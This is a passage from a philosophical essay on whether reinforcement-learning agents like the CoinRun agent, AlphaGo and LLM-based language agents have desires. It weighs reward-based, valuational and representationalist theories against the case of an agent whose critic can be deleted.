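A learner can also outgrow some of its critic's guidance. A beginner at chess learns that capturing pieces usually leads to winning, and so gives captures a high value. A strong player will give up a queen to force checkmate. The beginner's critic was steering toward positions from which it was easier to learn to win, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the beginner valued captured pieces for their own sake. The high value of open ground in CoinRun is similar.

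Haas's valuational theory of desire can accommodate this objection. It holds that to desire P is to attribute either reward or expected value to P, below the level of conscious thought. The beginner then desires to capture pieces, but only instrumentally. Haas's theory is meant to cover instrumental desires, unlike Arpaly and Schroeder's. The chess example would then show only that we need to look at reward as well as value to tell which desires are intrinsic.

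The theory still requires the agent to attribute value to some particular P, but a bare critic assigns one number to the whole frame. Haas suggests that we might eventually replace the everyday notion of desire with reward and expected value. For CoinRun, we would then report what earns the agent reward and where it expects reward, and stop asking what it wants. This is a reasonable option for an engineer, but it leaves that question unanswered.

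Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying values with expected value or intrinsic reward is incomplete. The title suggests that values also lie in which possibilities an agent considers. A loyal friend, for example, may never consider betrayal as an option, and so never have to give it a low value, in which case the friend's critic would not reveal the loyalty.

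### Reading the whole agent

Since each of these sources leaves something out, one option is to use all of them and attribute whatever desires make the best sense of the agent as a whole. The CoinRun agent's reward history is evidence that it desires the coin, while its behavior when the coin moves and its critic's insensitivity to the coin are evidence that it doesn't. On this approach, deleting the critic would remove some of our evidence without removing any desire.

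Considering everything about an agent works well when its parts mostly agree. But when the actor runs past the place the critic rates highest, we also need a way to decide how much weight each deserves. If several interpretations still do equally well after thorough testing, the content is indeterminate between them.

Language agents, which combine a large language model with other components such as a memory, appear much easier to interpret because they can keep their goals as English sentences. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, including the representationalist view that to desire P is to have an internal representation of P with the right causal powers. A stored sentence such as "collect the coin" would supply the content P, which a critic's numerical output lacks.

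A reward theorist would reply that a stored sentence isn't a desire unless it drives reward-based learning, however reliably the agent acts on it. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin instead questions whether language agents are agents at all, because they choose their outputs by querying a language model.

The talk *Desire homuncularism* takes the more demanding view that complex desires about the world have to be built out of simpler ones. AlphaGo seems to lack these simpler desires, so intuitively it doesn't "really care". If that is right, looking for content in a better place would not help with AlphaGo or, presumably, CoinRun, because there would be no desire to find.

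Butlin's forthcoming chapter "Desire in AI" considers arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems, and proposes using such cases to evaluate theories of desire. The deleted critic is a good test case. In people, the systems that learn from reward are so entangled with those that produce action that nobody could remove the first and leave every movement unchanged. An engineer can do this to a CoinRun agent by deleting a file. Theories of desire that rarely disagree about people then disagree about whether the agent wants anything.
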